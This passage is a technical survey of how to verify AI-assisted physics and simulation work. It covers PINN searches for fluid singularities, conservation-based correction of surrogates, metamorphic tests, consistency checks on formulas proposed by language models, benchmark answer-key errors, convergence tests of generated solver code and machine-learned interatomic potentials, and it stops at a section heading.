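In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Wang, Bennani and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities used PINNs to search for the shape and λ in three harder systems. One was the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) model, a one-dimensional simplification of the Euler equations. The others were the equations for flow through porous material and the Boussinesq equations, which, when the fluid has a boundary, closely match a version of the three-dimensional Euler equations.

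They were looking for unstable singularities, which even a slight disturbance prevents from forming. A simulation that steps forward in time drifts away from such a solution because its rounding errors act as disturbances. A PINN that solves the equation for the fixed shape avoids this problem because it takes no time steps.

The networks were small, with at most tens of thousands of adjustable parameters. Wang and colleagues built the known symmetries and the decay at large distances into the networks as hard constraints, which also steered the search away from trivial solutions. The equation itself remained a soft constraint. The usual training methods could not reduce its residual far enough, so the group used a Gauss–Newton optimizer, which accounts for the curvature of the loss. It reached a maximum residual of about 10⁻⁸ in roughly three hours on one graphics processor. For some solutions,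 the group then trained a second network to correct the first network's remaining error, which lowered the residual in the CCF model by another five orders of magnitude.

| Equations | Solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| CCF model | stable and first unstable | about 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF model | second unstable | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Porous material | stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq with boundary | stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

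The networks were trained to minimize the residual, so an additional check was valuable. Wang and colleagues linearized the equations around each solution and counted the independent ways a small disturbance would grow. The first unstable solution had one, the second had two, and so on, although nothing in the training required this. They also had a candidate for a fourth unstable Boussinesq solution, but could not determine its λ reliably.

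A residual of 10⁻¹³ is close to the hardware's rounding error and, according to Wang and colleagues, small enough for a computer-assisted proof in the CCF model. In September 2025 they listed that proof as a manuscript in preparation. The other solutions in the table were numerical candidates. Steep gradients had limited the accuracy of the more unstable solutions. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) then addressed this problem by scaling the residual according to the gradient.

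### What mathematicians had proved by November 2026

For the Euler equations with a boundary, Chen and Hou had already proved that smooth flows with finite energy in a cylinder can blow up, a theorem that *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates in a computer-assisted proof* (2026) restates. A PINN had also found the shape of this blow-up, but the proof used a shape computed by conventional time-stepping, as *High precision PINNs in unbounded domains* (2025) notes.

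The problem is harder without a boundary. In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) used a PINN to find an approximate blow-up in unbounded space. Training consistently failed when they imposed a mirror symmetry along the axis of the flow, but worked when they dropped it and let the singularity drift along the axis. Imposing a mathematically valid symmetry can therefore make a solution harder for a network to find.

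Ganeshram and colleagues converted the network's output into piecewise polynomials, which are easier to bound rigorously. They then used interval arithmetic to bound the residual to the order of 10⁻⁵ in the mean-square sense and 10⁻³ at its worst point. Two theoretical results provided independent checks. The group defines λ so that lengths shrink as (T − t)^λ before a blow-up at time T. When λ was learned during training, it settled close to 0.5, the value singled out in earlier theoretical work. The fluid's rotation also fades slowly enough with distance that theorems ruling out blow-up for rapidly fading flows do not apply.

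This is still not a proof. According to the companion paper by Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues (2026), *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, a proof must also show that a flow starting near the approximate shape stays near it until the blow-up. This requires the damping of disturbances to outweigh both the residual and the nonlinear effects. The paper reduces the problem to a long but finite list of constants that interval arithmetic must bound. If the damping turns out too weak, some of the estimates will need sharpening. How small the residual must be depends on these constants, so there is no universal threshold.

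Other researchers reached proofs first, using language models much more heavily. In September 2026, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which contains an AI-generated proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That proof allows an external force to act on the fluid. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), released in November, describes two proofs of blow-up without an external force, one for the Euler equations by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu and one for Navier–Stokes by Alpöge and Buckmaster. Both were made with extensive AI help and have Lean versions.

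The proof for the Navier–Stokes equations without a force follows the strategy described above. It starts from an approximate numerical solution and uses rigorous perturbation theory to show that an exact solution exists. The Lean version assumes that a suitable numerical solution exists, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, and a separate interval-arithmetic computation covers that part. As of 21 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released the numerical solution or the computation, so other people could check the argument but not the numbers it starts from.

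Computer-assisted proofs can be hard to follow. *Asymptotically self-similar finite-time blowups of the generalized Constantin–Lax–Majda model* (2026) studies a one-dimensional model of the Euler blow-up for which such a proof already existed. The paper replaces it with a proof that needs no computer, because most readers would find the earlier one hard to digest and reproduce.

### Certifying a periodic solution

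The same kind of proof can test a model learned from data. In a chaotic system, comparing the model's path with the true one is informative only for a short time, because small differences soon grow large. Periodic solutions, which return to their starting state and repeat, avoid this problem. A tester can treat the whole cycle as one unknown, so errors don't build up over a long forecast.

Loh and Mireles James (2026), in *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, fit a polynomial model, not a neural network, to data from a known equation. They find a periodic solution of the fitted model and substitute it, unchanged, into the known equation. If the residual and the linearization satisfy the conditions of a fixed-point argument, the known equation must have a periodic solution within a calculated distance of the approximate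 one.

One test used the Mackey–Glass equation, a model of physiological control in which a quantity's rate of change depends on its earlier value. A model fitted to a single recorded series produced a cycle proven to lie within 0.0006 of a true one. Another test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time, and certified a cycle to within 0.00001 of a true one. Neither proof required using the true equation to correct the cycle.

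The second result is a weaker test of learning because Loh and Mireles James trained that model on exact rates of change from a truncated version of the equation. That version is a quadratic polynomial, so a quadratic fit could recover it almost perfectly. When they instead used recordings from fixed positions, like those from a network of weather stations, the candidates improved as they added sensors. But the fitted models became unstable beyond about 24 sensors, before any candidate was accurate enough to certify without correction. They could certify one after refining it with the true equation.

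A certificate of this kind covers only one cycle. It does not show that the cycle is stable or that the model has the right long-term statistics. A failed attempt doesn't mean the model is wrong, because the bounds in the proof may be too loose. The method also needs the true equation, so it can't be used for systems known only from measurements.

### Correcting a surrogate's total

Most surrogates have no comparable theorem. They predict a flow on a grid or mesh, often in large time steps, and the spacing may be too coarse for a meaningful residual. A conservation budget is easier to check because it needs only the total amount in a region and the flow across its edges. It also remains valid at a shock, where the derivatives in the equation do not exist.

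Hansen, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws*, turned this budget into a corrector called ProbConserv. It works with any surrogate that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty. Let μ be the list of predicted values and Σ their covariance matrix, which holds the uncertainties and how they are related. A matrix G adds up the values to give the total, and b is the total that the budget requires, which is the starting amount plus inflow minus outflow. The corrected prediction is

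μ′ = μ − ΣGᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(Gμ − b)

The corrector uses the standard formula for updating a normal distribution after learning its total exactly, which changes the most uncertain values the most. Suppose a surrogate predicts amounts of 3, 4 and 2 in three cells, with independent errors whose variances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the total should be 10, the prediction is one unit short. The corrector adds 0.1 to each of the first two cells and 0.8 to the third, which gives 3.1, 4.1 and 2.8. Simple rescaling would have added the most to the second cell, just because it holds the most.

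Hansen and colleagues tested ProbConserv on a family of diffusion equations that ranges from ordinary heat flow to the Stefan problem, in which a sharp front moves as a material melts. It performed about as well as competing methods on the easy cases, and better on the hard ones than methods that did not guarantee conservation. It also located the moving front more accurately, so enforcing the conservation law improved the predictions in these cases as well as ensuring conservation.

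The correction can be wrong if the uncertainties or the required total are wrong. If the missing unit belonged in the first cell, where the surrogate's uncertainty was low, the corrector would put most of it in the wrong place. If the required total were 6 instead of 10, the same formula would give 2.7, 3.7 and −0.4, which add up to 6 but include a negative amount of material. As with other correctors, the check is informative when applied to the raw output, whose imbalance here is Gμ − b.

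### Comparing two runs of the same surrogate

Metamorphic testing checks a surrogate against known relations between solutions instead of the solutions themselves. The tester runs the surrogate, changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the solution, runs it again and compares the results. For example, if the tester mirrors a flow from top to bottom, the new prediction should be the mirror image of the old one, with the vertical velocity reversed.

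Li and colleagues applied this method to MeshGraphNets, networks that predict a flow by passing information between neighbouring points of a mesh. They accept a relation as a test only if it meets four conditions:

- there is a physical or software reason for it to hold
- the changed input satisfies the assumptions behind that reason
- the boundaries keep their meaning, and the tester can map one output onto the other
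- the tolerance is larger than the numerical error of the measurement itself

The third condition ruled out the mirror test for the wing, because the wing met the air at an angle and its mirror image was therefore a different problem. An exact mirror test was also impossible for the cylinder, which sat 7.2 mm off centre and whose mesh points had no exact mirror partners. An approximate test failed in all 180 trials, but the mismatched mesh could have caused the failures.

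Li and colleagues then built a perfectly symmetric channel for an exact mirror test. Six trained versions of the network failed the test on all three inputs. In the one trial they describe in detail, the mismatch between the two predictions was 1.10 times the size of the prediction, although the same network's median error on ordinary one-step forecasts was only 2.2 percent. The networks had clearly not learned the symmetry. But the channel contained no cylinder and was unlike anything in the training data, so the size of the mismatch is weak evidence of how the networks would perform in ordinary use.

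Fourier neural operators are surrogates that process a field as a sum of waves. On periodic problems, shifting the input sideways shifted the output by the same amount in all 24 trials, as one would expect, since their design favours treating every position alike. The networks would have had to learn the conservation law, and in all 24 conservation trials the total changed by more than it did in the reference solution.

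Further work with planted faults showed that a larger error can be harder to catch. One fault set the vertical velocity to zero at mesh points selected by index number. Renumbering the points changed which ones were affected, so the renumbering test caught the fault even when it affected 99 percent of them. No test caught it when it affected every point, because a vertical velocity of zero everywhere is unchanged by renumbering or mirroring, and it did not raise the measured net outflow enough to trigger an alarm. The tests also failed to detect when the whole output was multiplied by a constant, at every factor from 1.1 to 4.

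More symmetry tests like these would not expose these faults, because the faulty outputs have the same symmetries. Comparing the outputs with even one reliable measurement of the flow speed would reveal one that is four times too large.

### Whether the surrogate is worth using

A surrogate can pass all these tests and still have no advantage over a conventional solver. In *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 articles in which researchers claimed to beat a standard numerical method on a fluid problem, and found that 60 (79 percent) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast but inaccurate network with a slower and much more accurate solver, and others used a solver that was inefficient for the problem. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers seldom report negative results.

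The choice of baseline simulation can greatly change a surrogate's claimed speed-up. In a typical three-dimensional simulation, making the grid four times coarser in each direction also allows time steps four times as long, which cuts the computation by a factor of 4⁴ = 256. If a surrogate runs 200 times faster than the fine simulation but is only as accurate as the coarse one, the coarse simulation is the better choice. Researchers have also studied the errors of such solvers for decades, and many of these solvers conserve mass by construction.

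Wang and colleagues replied to this criticism in their paper on singularities. They do not propose PINNs as general-purpose solvers or claim a gain in speed, since they were looking for solutions that nobody had found before. That answer is reasonable for their work, where a residual near 10⁻¹³ is valuable however long it took to reach. But a surrogate meant mainly to save time should still be compared with the fastest conventional method that reaches the same accuracy.

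## Formulas and simulation code written by AI

Language models can write formulas, derivations and programs, which a person can inspect line by line. This is harder with a surrogate, which returns numbers and has millions of weights that do not explain how it reached them. Physicists have a set of quick consistency checks for written work of this kind, and the checks apply in the same way whether a student or a language model wrote it.

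### Checking a formula by hand

Two masses, m₁ and m₂, hang from the ends of a light string that runs over a light, frictionless pulley. When someone lets go, m₁ moves downwards with acceleration

a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The units are right because the masses cancel, which leaves the units of g. Swapping the two masses should reverse the motion, and it does change the sign of a. In the limiting case m₂ = 0, the other mass should fall freely, and the formula gives a = g.

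The formula must also agree with the conservation of energy. After m₁ has fallen a distance h from rest, both masses move at speed v, where v² = 2ah. Their kinetic energy, ½(m₁ + m₂)v², must equal the potential energy they have lost, (m₁ − m₂)gh. The table applies these checks to the correct formula and four wrong ones.

| Formula for a | Units | Sign changes on swapping | a = g when m₂ = 0 | Energy |
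|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| g(m₁ − m₂) | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| g m₁/(m₁ + m₂) | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| g(m₁ − m₂)/(2m₁ + 2m₂) | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²) | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The formula with squares passes three of the checks and fails only the energy check. For masses of 2 kg and 1 kg, it gives an acceleration of 0.6g instead of g/3, so after a fall of one metre the masses would have gained 17.7 joules of kinetic energy from 9.8 joules of potential energy. Formulas with cubes or any other positive power would also pass the first three checks, so infinitely many wrong formulas pass them.

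Adding more checks does not always help, because one check may already imply another. Any formula that changes sign when the masses are swapped must give zero when they are equal, so also checking that equal masses balance adds nothing. The energy check is decisive here because the system can move in only one way, so solving the energy equation for the acceleration *a* gives the correct formula.

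### A conjectured formula for gluons

Gluons are particles that carry the strong force between quarks. Physicists describe their collisions with scattering amplitudes, numbers used to calculate the probability of each outcome. The standard method adds up Feynman diagrams, one for each way the process can happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles.

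Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes how it spins relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had often presumed that an amplitude with only one minus gluon is zero at tree level, the approximation that leaves out diagrams with closed loops. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual argument for this fails when the momenta line up in a particular way, called half-collinear. This alignment is possible with complex momenta or in Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space. It has no counterpart in ordinary collisions, so physicists have to check the result for mathematical consistency instead of testing it by experiment.

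The group derived a recursion, a rule that builds the amplitude for n gluons from smaller pieces and is equivalent to adding up the diagrams. The results quickly became unwieldy, with 32 terms for six gluons. In one region, where a single minus gluon decays into plus gluons, the formulas for three to six gluons simplified to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, conjectured the general pattern:

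A₁₂…ₙ = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) × the product of (sg_{m,m+1} + sg_{1,2…m}) for m = 2 to n − 1

Each sg is +1 or −1 and compares the directions of two momenta. The symbol sg_{1,2…m} compares gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Half of each bracket is −1, 0 or 1, so the whole amplitude is too. (This is the amplitude after the removal of some standard factors.)

Guevara and colleagues list five properties that the amplitudes must have:

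- Cyclicity: moving the first gluon to the end of the order changes nothing.
- Reflection: reversing the order multiplies the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ.
- U(1) decoupling: if one gluon is inserted at every position among the others, the resulting amplitudes add up to zero.
- The Kleiss–Kuijf relations: certain other sums over different orders are also zero.
- Weinberg's soft theorem: as one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude becomes a known factor times the amplitude without that gluon.

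The soft theorem is a limiting case, and the others resemble the swap of the two masses. All of them can be tried by hand for four gluons. Suppose the three outgoing gluons have equal energies and their directions are the numbers a, b and c, in that order. Conservation of momentum gives the incoming gluon the average direction μ, and the formula becomes

A = ¼ [sg(a − μ) + sg(a − b)] [sg(b − c) + sg(μ − c)]

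where sg now simply means the sign of the number in brackets. For the directions 3, 1 and −4, the average is 0 and A = 1. The orders 1, −4, 3 and −4, 3, 1 give −1 and 0. The three amplitudes add up to zero, as U(1) decoupling requires.

A wrong formula could still pass all five checks. Each check says that some combination of amplitudes is zero or that one amplitude is proportional to another, so doubling every amplitude would make no difference. The flow tests of Li and colleagues had the same limitation. An amplitude of zero for every number of gluons would also pass all five, and zero was the answer that physicists had presumed. Cyclicity is an even weaker check, because the conjecture covers only the region where gluon 1 is the incoming one, and Guevara and colleagues use cyclicity to extend it to the other regions. The remaining four properties do restrict the formula, but the paper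 does not show that they rule out every other formula. A pattern that holds for up to six gluons could also have failed at seven.

An internal OpenAI model produced a proof that settled these questions, and the physicists checked it by hand with the recursion. The recursion adds up contributions from every way of splitting the ordered gluons into consecutive groups. In the decay region, any group of two or more gluons contributes zero, so the only term left is the one where each gluon forms its own group. Rewriting this term gives the conjectured product for any number of gluons. The proof covers only the decay region, and the physicists say the general formula outside it is longer.

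### Formulas that come with a certificate

*Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) introduced AI-Hilbert, an older method that produces the formula and the proof together. It looks for polynomial laws that agree with both experimental data and a list of axioms, which must also be polynomial equations or inequalities.

For the two masses, the axioms are Newton's law for each mass, where T is the tension in the string:

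m₁g − T − m₁a = 0
T − m₂g − m₂a = 0

Adding them removes T and gives (m₁ − m₂)g − (m₁ + m₂)a = 0, which is the correct formula. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, here 1 and 1, that turns the axioms into the result. In general, a certificate writes the new law q as

q = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + …

where the p's are the axioms and the α's are polynomials. Axioms that are inequalities need multipliers that can never be negative, such as sums of squares. Finding the multipliers can be hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying out the right-hand side. The formula with squares can't have a certificate, because masses of 2 kg and 1 kg with a = g/3 satisfy both axioms but not that formula.

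A certificate guarantees only that the formula follows from the axioms. A real pulley has mass and takes energy to turn. If it is a solid disc of 2 kg, the masses in the example accelerate at g/4 instead of g/3, although the certificate for g/3 is still valid. Measurements can reveal this error, so it matters that AI-Hilbert also uses data. The axioms narrow the range of possible laws, which should reduce the amount of data needed.

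### Agreement with a result that was already known

When a new theory has no complete proof, physicists often test it by using it to recalculate something they already know. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, November 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity and uses it to calculate the entropy of a black hole. According to the preprint, several of its calculations and proofs came from months of back-and-forth work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which used about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

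The main part of a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon. In suitable units, we can call this part s. The physicist Ashoke Sen had earlier calculated the first quantum correction for a large black hole of fixed mass, counting its states at every angular momentum:

S = s + (106/45) log s

Chandrasekaran's calculation gives the same coefficient. A fraction like 106/45 is very unlikely to come up by chance, so the match looks impressive. But both calculations use the same term for the effect of the black hole's curvature on quantum fluctuations, and the preprint's own numbers show that this term accounts for the entire coefficient:

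(53/45) × (64π²/16π²) × ½ = 106/45

The remaining steps contribute −½ for treating the black hole's radius separately, +1 for adding up a range of areas, −1 for dividing by the width of that range, and +½ for converting from area to mass. These add up to zero. The match therefore shows that the calculation is consistent and that the new theory can accommodate the older term, but it is much weaker evidence for the theory's new parts.

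The match was also not an independent check, because the answer was already known. The preprint cites Sen's result, and GPT-6 Astra may well have learned it in training. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave the model 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, many of which relied on formulas from the literature. It solved 49 with web access and 46 without. The researchers conclude that leading models have memorized large parts of the field.

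Knowing the answer can bias a calculation even if everyone is honest. People look for mistakes when the result disagrees with the known value and tend to stop once it agrees. A language model that knows the target may similarly favour steps that lead to it. A wrong coefficient would still have been useful as evidence of an error or a real conflict with Sen's method.

Agreement would be stronger evidence if nobody had calculated the quantity before. The preprint predicts the distribution of the black hole's possible horizon areas, which another group could try to derive by a different method. Chandrasekaran also names the scattering of two gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, as an important test, but leaves that calculation to future work.

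The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim rejected the paper's main claim within days of its release. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, proposes three quick checks for any such theory:

- It should give the right entropy by counting a black hole's microscopic states. Oppenheim objects that the preprint uses an older mathematical argument instead, and that its proof that the number of states is finite assumes what it sets out to show.
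- It should have the symmetry of general relativity, under which the choice of coordinates makes no physical difference. According to Oppenheim, the preprint imposes this symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms.
- It should reduce to general relativity in the classical limit. The preprint derives Einstein's equations in this limit, but Oppenheim says the argument relies on an energy operator that it never constructs.

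If the preprint assumes the symmetry of general relativity, finding that symmetry in the results is no more informative than checking that a neural network satisfies a hard constraint built into it. The open question is whether the axioms are consistent.

Oppenheim also asked a group of agents running Claude, Anthropic's language model, to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21 and judged that the preprint solved one, avoided seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim works on a competing theory and did not check every detail of the agents' work. But some of the gaps do not depend on the agents' judgement, since Chandrasekaran lists as open questions whether the chosen quantum state is unique and whether different ways of ordering the operators would lead to different predictions.

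Oppenheim points out that physics has no equivalent of Lean, the proof-checking language used in the recent results on fluid singularities. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe gravity.

### When the reference answer is wrong

An answer key is an oracle that can contain errors. Specialists contributed the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval and said that a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. When the organizers first graded GPT-6 Astra, they marked several correct answers wrong. They then consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After these corrections, the model had failed only one problem, which asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either.

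Each model attempted the set only once with web access and once without, so small differences between scores mean little. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, in most cases numbers that are hard to guess. Grading this way gives good evidence that an answer is right, but it does not test the derivation. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, states that numerical agreement alone does not validate an analytical argument. It separates 63 problems that ask for a published result from 43 that change the theoretical conditions, so that recalling the published formula is not enough.

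One problem in TheoPhysEval shows why it is useful to change the conditions of a published calculation. The problem is based on a paper about black holes in five dimensions but requires the answer in four. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions.

Errors in answer keys are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues at Yale (2026) asked physicists to review 308 apparent errors by language models on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to the benchmark's question or reference answer, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for the rope tension P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Another question did not specify a convention, which left its answer uncertain by a factor of four.

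After the corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and from 61.0 to 87.2 percent on a condensed matter theory benchmark. The physicists removed questions they could not repair, and in some benchmarks they removed all the flawed questions, so the scores before and after are not strictly comparable.

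The standard checks would have caught some of the model's real errors. One question was whether a certain system must be superconducting, and the system's conditions included the limiting case in which electrons cannot hop between sites. No current can flow there, but the model answered yes in all four attempts.

Another question concerned a projectile that explodes in flight. Without air resistance, the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path. In all four attempts, the model applied this rule to the places where the fragments landed, but the rule describes the fragments' positions at a single moment, and they can land at different times. Ansari and colleagues class this as applying a correct principle outside its scope. Checking that the centre of mass moves correctly would not have revealed the mistake, because the principle itself was right.

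### Testing simulation code

Programs can be wrong in ways that formulas cannot. A simulation replaces a continuous fluid with values on a grid, so even correct code has some error, but this error should shrink in a predictable way as the grid becomes finer. If h is the spacing between grid points, the usual rule is

E(h) ≈ Chᵖ

where E is the error, C is a constant and p is the order of the method. The error on two grids is enough to estimate p:

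p ≈ log(E(h₁)/E(h₂)) / log(h₁/h₂)

For example, if halving the spacing reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02, then p = log 4/log 2 = 2. A second-order method that gives p = 1 probably contains a mistake, even if its results look plausible. The order also affects how much computation is needed. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes a grid 100 times finer with a first-order method and ten times finer with a second-order one.

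*CodePDE* (2025) applied this convergence test to solvers written by 16 language models. The equations included the travelling wave and Burgers' equation from the previous section, and compressible flow. Each program ran on successively finer grids and passed if its error fell at an expected rate. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, failed only 8.6 percent of the tests, largely because it kept to simple first-order methods, so a low failure rate can reflect the simplicity of the methods used. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 wrote many more higher-order solvers and still had reasonably low failure rates. *PDE-SHARP* (2025), which averaged the order over grids typically spaced at h, h/2 and h/4, also found that most solvers written by language models were first-order. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

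A convergence test needs something to measure the error against. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a review, describes a system that runs the generated code, repairs it using error messages, and improves it further by comparing the results with reference solutions. This is a sensible way to develop code, but those solutions then no longer provide an independent check, so the tester needs new cases.

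Without a reference solution, testers often compare the results on successive grids with each other. This can show that the code settles on an answer, but not that it is the right one. A common mistake in solving Burgers' equation shows the difference. Suppose u is 1 to the left of x = 0 and 0 to the right. The correct solution is a shock that moves to the right at speed ½. A programmer, or a language model, might translate u ∂u/∂x directly into code that updates each grid value by

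uᵢ → uᵢ − (Δt/h) uᵢ(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

where Δt is the time step. To the left of the jump, neighbouring values are equal, so nothing changes. To the right, uᵢ is zero, so nothing changes there either. The shock never moves, however fine the grid, and comparing grids would suggest that the code had converged perfectly. On a smooth wave, before any shock forms, the same code would pass an ordinary convergence test as a first-order method.

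A budget check finds the mistake without a reference solution. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the total of u starts at 1. The flux u²/2 brings in ½ per unit of time at the left edge, and nothing leaves at the right, so the total should reach 1.5 at t = 1. In the faulty code, it stays at 1. Rewriting the update as a difference of fluxes fixes the error:

uᵢ → uᵢ − (Δt/h)(uᵢ²/2 − uᵢ₋₁²/2)

Whatever leaves one grid cell now enters the next, so the total changes only through the edges of the grid, and the shock moves at the right speed. The budget balances by construction, so checking that it balances is no longer an independent test.

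## Machine-learned forces between atoms

An interatomic potential takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and gives their potential energy, V. The force on an atom at position r is the slope of V with the sign reversed:

f = −∂V/∂r

Chemists use the forces between atoms in molecular dynamics, which moves every atom in tiny time steps according to Newton's laws, and in geometry optimization, which follows the forces downhill to a stable structure. Older potentials are short formulas, such as the Lennard-Jones potential, in which two atoms repel at close range and attract weakly when further apart. Machine-learned potentials replace the formula with a network trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, mostly density functional theory. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of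 these networks now cover a wide range of chemistry, and that researchers can often fine-tune them for a particular material with very little extra data.

The true V obeys several exact laws. It stays the same if the whole structure is moved, rotated or reflected, or if two atoms of the same element swap places. The forces are also conservative, so moving the atoms and returning them to where they started takes no net work. Developers disagree about which of these laws to build into a network and which it can learn from data.

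### Features that turn with the molecule

Two of the laws are easy to build in. If a network uses only the positions of atoms relative to their neighbours, shifting the whole structure doesn't change its output, and if it sums the neighbours' contributions, their order doesn't matter either. Rotation is harder because the forces must rotate with the structure.

One solution is to use only the distances between atoms, which rotation doesn't change, but this discards useful information. In a water molecule, both hydrogens are 0.96 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from the oxygen. Any sum of functions of these two distances is the same whether the molecule is bent or straight. The network could instead add up the two arrows that point from the oxygen to the hydrogens. These cancel in a straight molecule, but in a real one, which is bent at 104.5 degrees, they add up to an arrow 1.18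 Å long that points between the hydrogens. If the molecule rotates, this arrow turns with it and keeps its length.

Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021), in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*, built a network called NequIP on this principle. It describes each atom by a set of features, which include plain numbers, arrows (vectors) and more complicated directional objects (tensors). In each layer, every atom collects features from its neighbours through a filter of the form

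F = R(r) Y(direction)

where R is a learned function of the distance r, and Y is a fixed function of the direction that is known to turn correctly. All the filter's learned weights are in R, which rotation cannot affect, so training cannot break the symmetry.

The network must also combine features in ways that keep them turning correctly. The dot product of two arrows gives a number that rotation leaves unchanged, and the cross product gives an arrow that turns with the other two. NequIP uses these and their equivalents for higher-order tensors. Multiplying arrows component by component fails because the length of the result can change with rotation. For example, the arrow (1, 0) multiplied by itself gives (1, 0), which has length 1. After a turn of 45 degrees, the arrow is (0.71, 0.71), and the same rule gives (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. The last layer of the network keeps only the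 plain numbers and turns them into one energy per atom, and the sum of these energies is V.

In NequIP, each message between atoms depends on only two atoms at a time, so information about larger groups builds up over several layers. Batatia, Kovács and colleagues (2022), in *MACE*, found a cheap way to include larger groups in a single layer. Their network first adds up the neighbours' features and then multiplies the sums:

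(Σⱼ aⱼ)(Σₖ aₖ) = Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼaₖ

With 30 neighbours, the right-hand side contains 900 products, but the left-hand side needs only a sum of 30 terms and one multiplication. In the simple case of a water molecule, the squared length of the summed arrow depends on the angle between the hydrogens. With products of up to three sums, MACE reached its full accuracy in two layers, while comparable networks needed up to five.

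Building rotational equivariance into a network can greatly reduce the training data it needs. Batzner and colleagues obtained accurate potentials from fewer than 1,000 quantum-mechanical calculations, and sometimes from only 100. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from equivariance itself. Batatia and colleagues found that equivariant messages in MACE lowered the error but barely changed how quickly it fell as the training set grew. According to Creed and colleagues, the advantage often disappears in comparisons between networks with similar numbers of parameters.

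### Measuring how far forces are from conservative

NequIP and MACE obtain the forces by differentiating the potential energy V, so their forces are conservative whatever the weights. Some newer networks, including ORB and EquiformerV2, output the forces directly. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2025) reports that skipping the differentiation makes them 2 to 3 times faster. However, directly predicted forces need not be the gradient of any energy.

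The difference shows up in the Jacobian, J, a table of how each force component responds when each atom moves in each direction. If the forces come from an energy, J is symmetric. Pushing atom A to the right and measuring the upward force on atom B gives the same response as pushing B upwards and measuring the force to the right on A. Bigi and colleagues measure the violation by

λ = ‖J_anti‖ / ‖J‖, where J_anti = (J − Jᵀ)/2

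Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. λ is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part.

Even a small λ can matter, as a bead on a spring in a plane shows. Suppose that a network has learned the spring's force almost perfectly but adds a slight sideways push:

fₓ = −kx − εy, f_y = −ky + εx

For these forces, λ is ε/√(k² + ε²). If the bead circles anticlockwise at radius r, the sideways push does work 2πεr² each lap, while the bead's total energy is kr². With λ = 0.004, the energy grows by 2.5 percent per lap and doubles in about 28 laps, although the force is never wrong by more than 0.4 percent. A bead circling clockwise loses energy at the same rate. Any other motion combines the two circular motions, and the anticlockwise part eventually dominates.

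Bigi and colleagues tested direct-force networks on water and found λ between 0.004 and 0.032. The asymmetry fell off more slowly with distance than the forces' overall response. The two were similar in size for atoms about 6 Å apart, so the asymmetry has its largest relative effect on the slow, collective motions of many molecules.

Another test added up the work as one molecule in liquid water was rotated, deformed and returned to its starting point. For conservative networks, the total was zero to within rounding error. For direct ones, it ranged from −410 to 132 millielectronvolts (meV), compared with a typical thermal energy of about 26 meV at room temperature. The result depends heavily on the path. ORB's total, 15 meV, was the closest to zero of the direct networks, but ORB was one of the worst at conserving energy in a full simulation.

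### Simulated water that heats up

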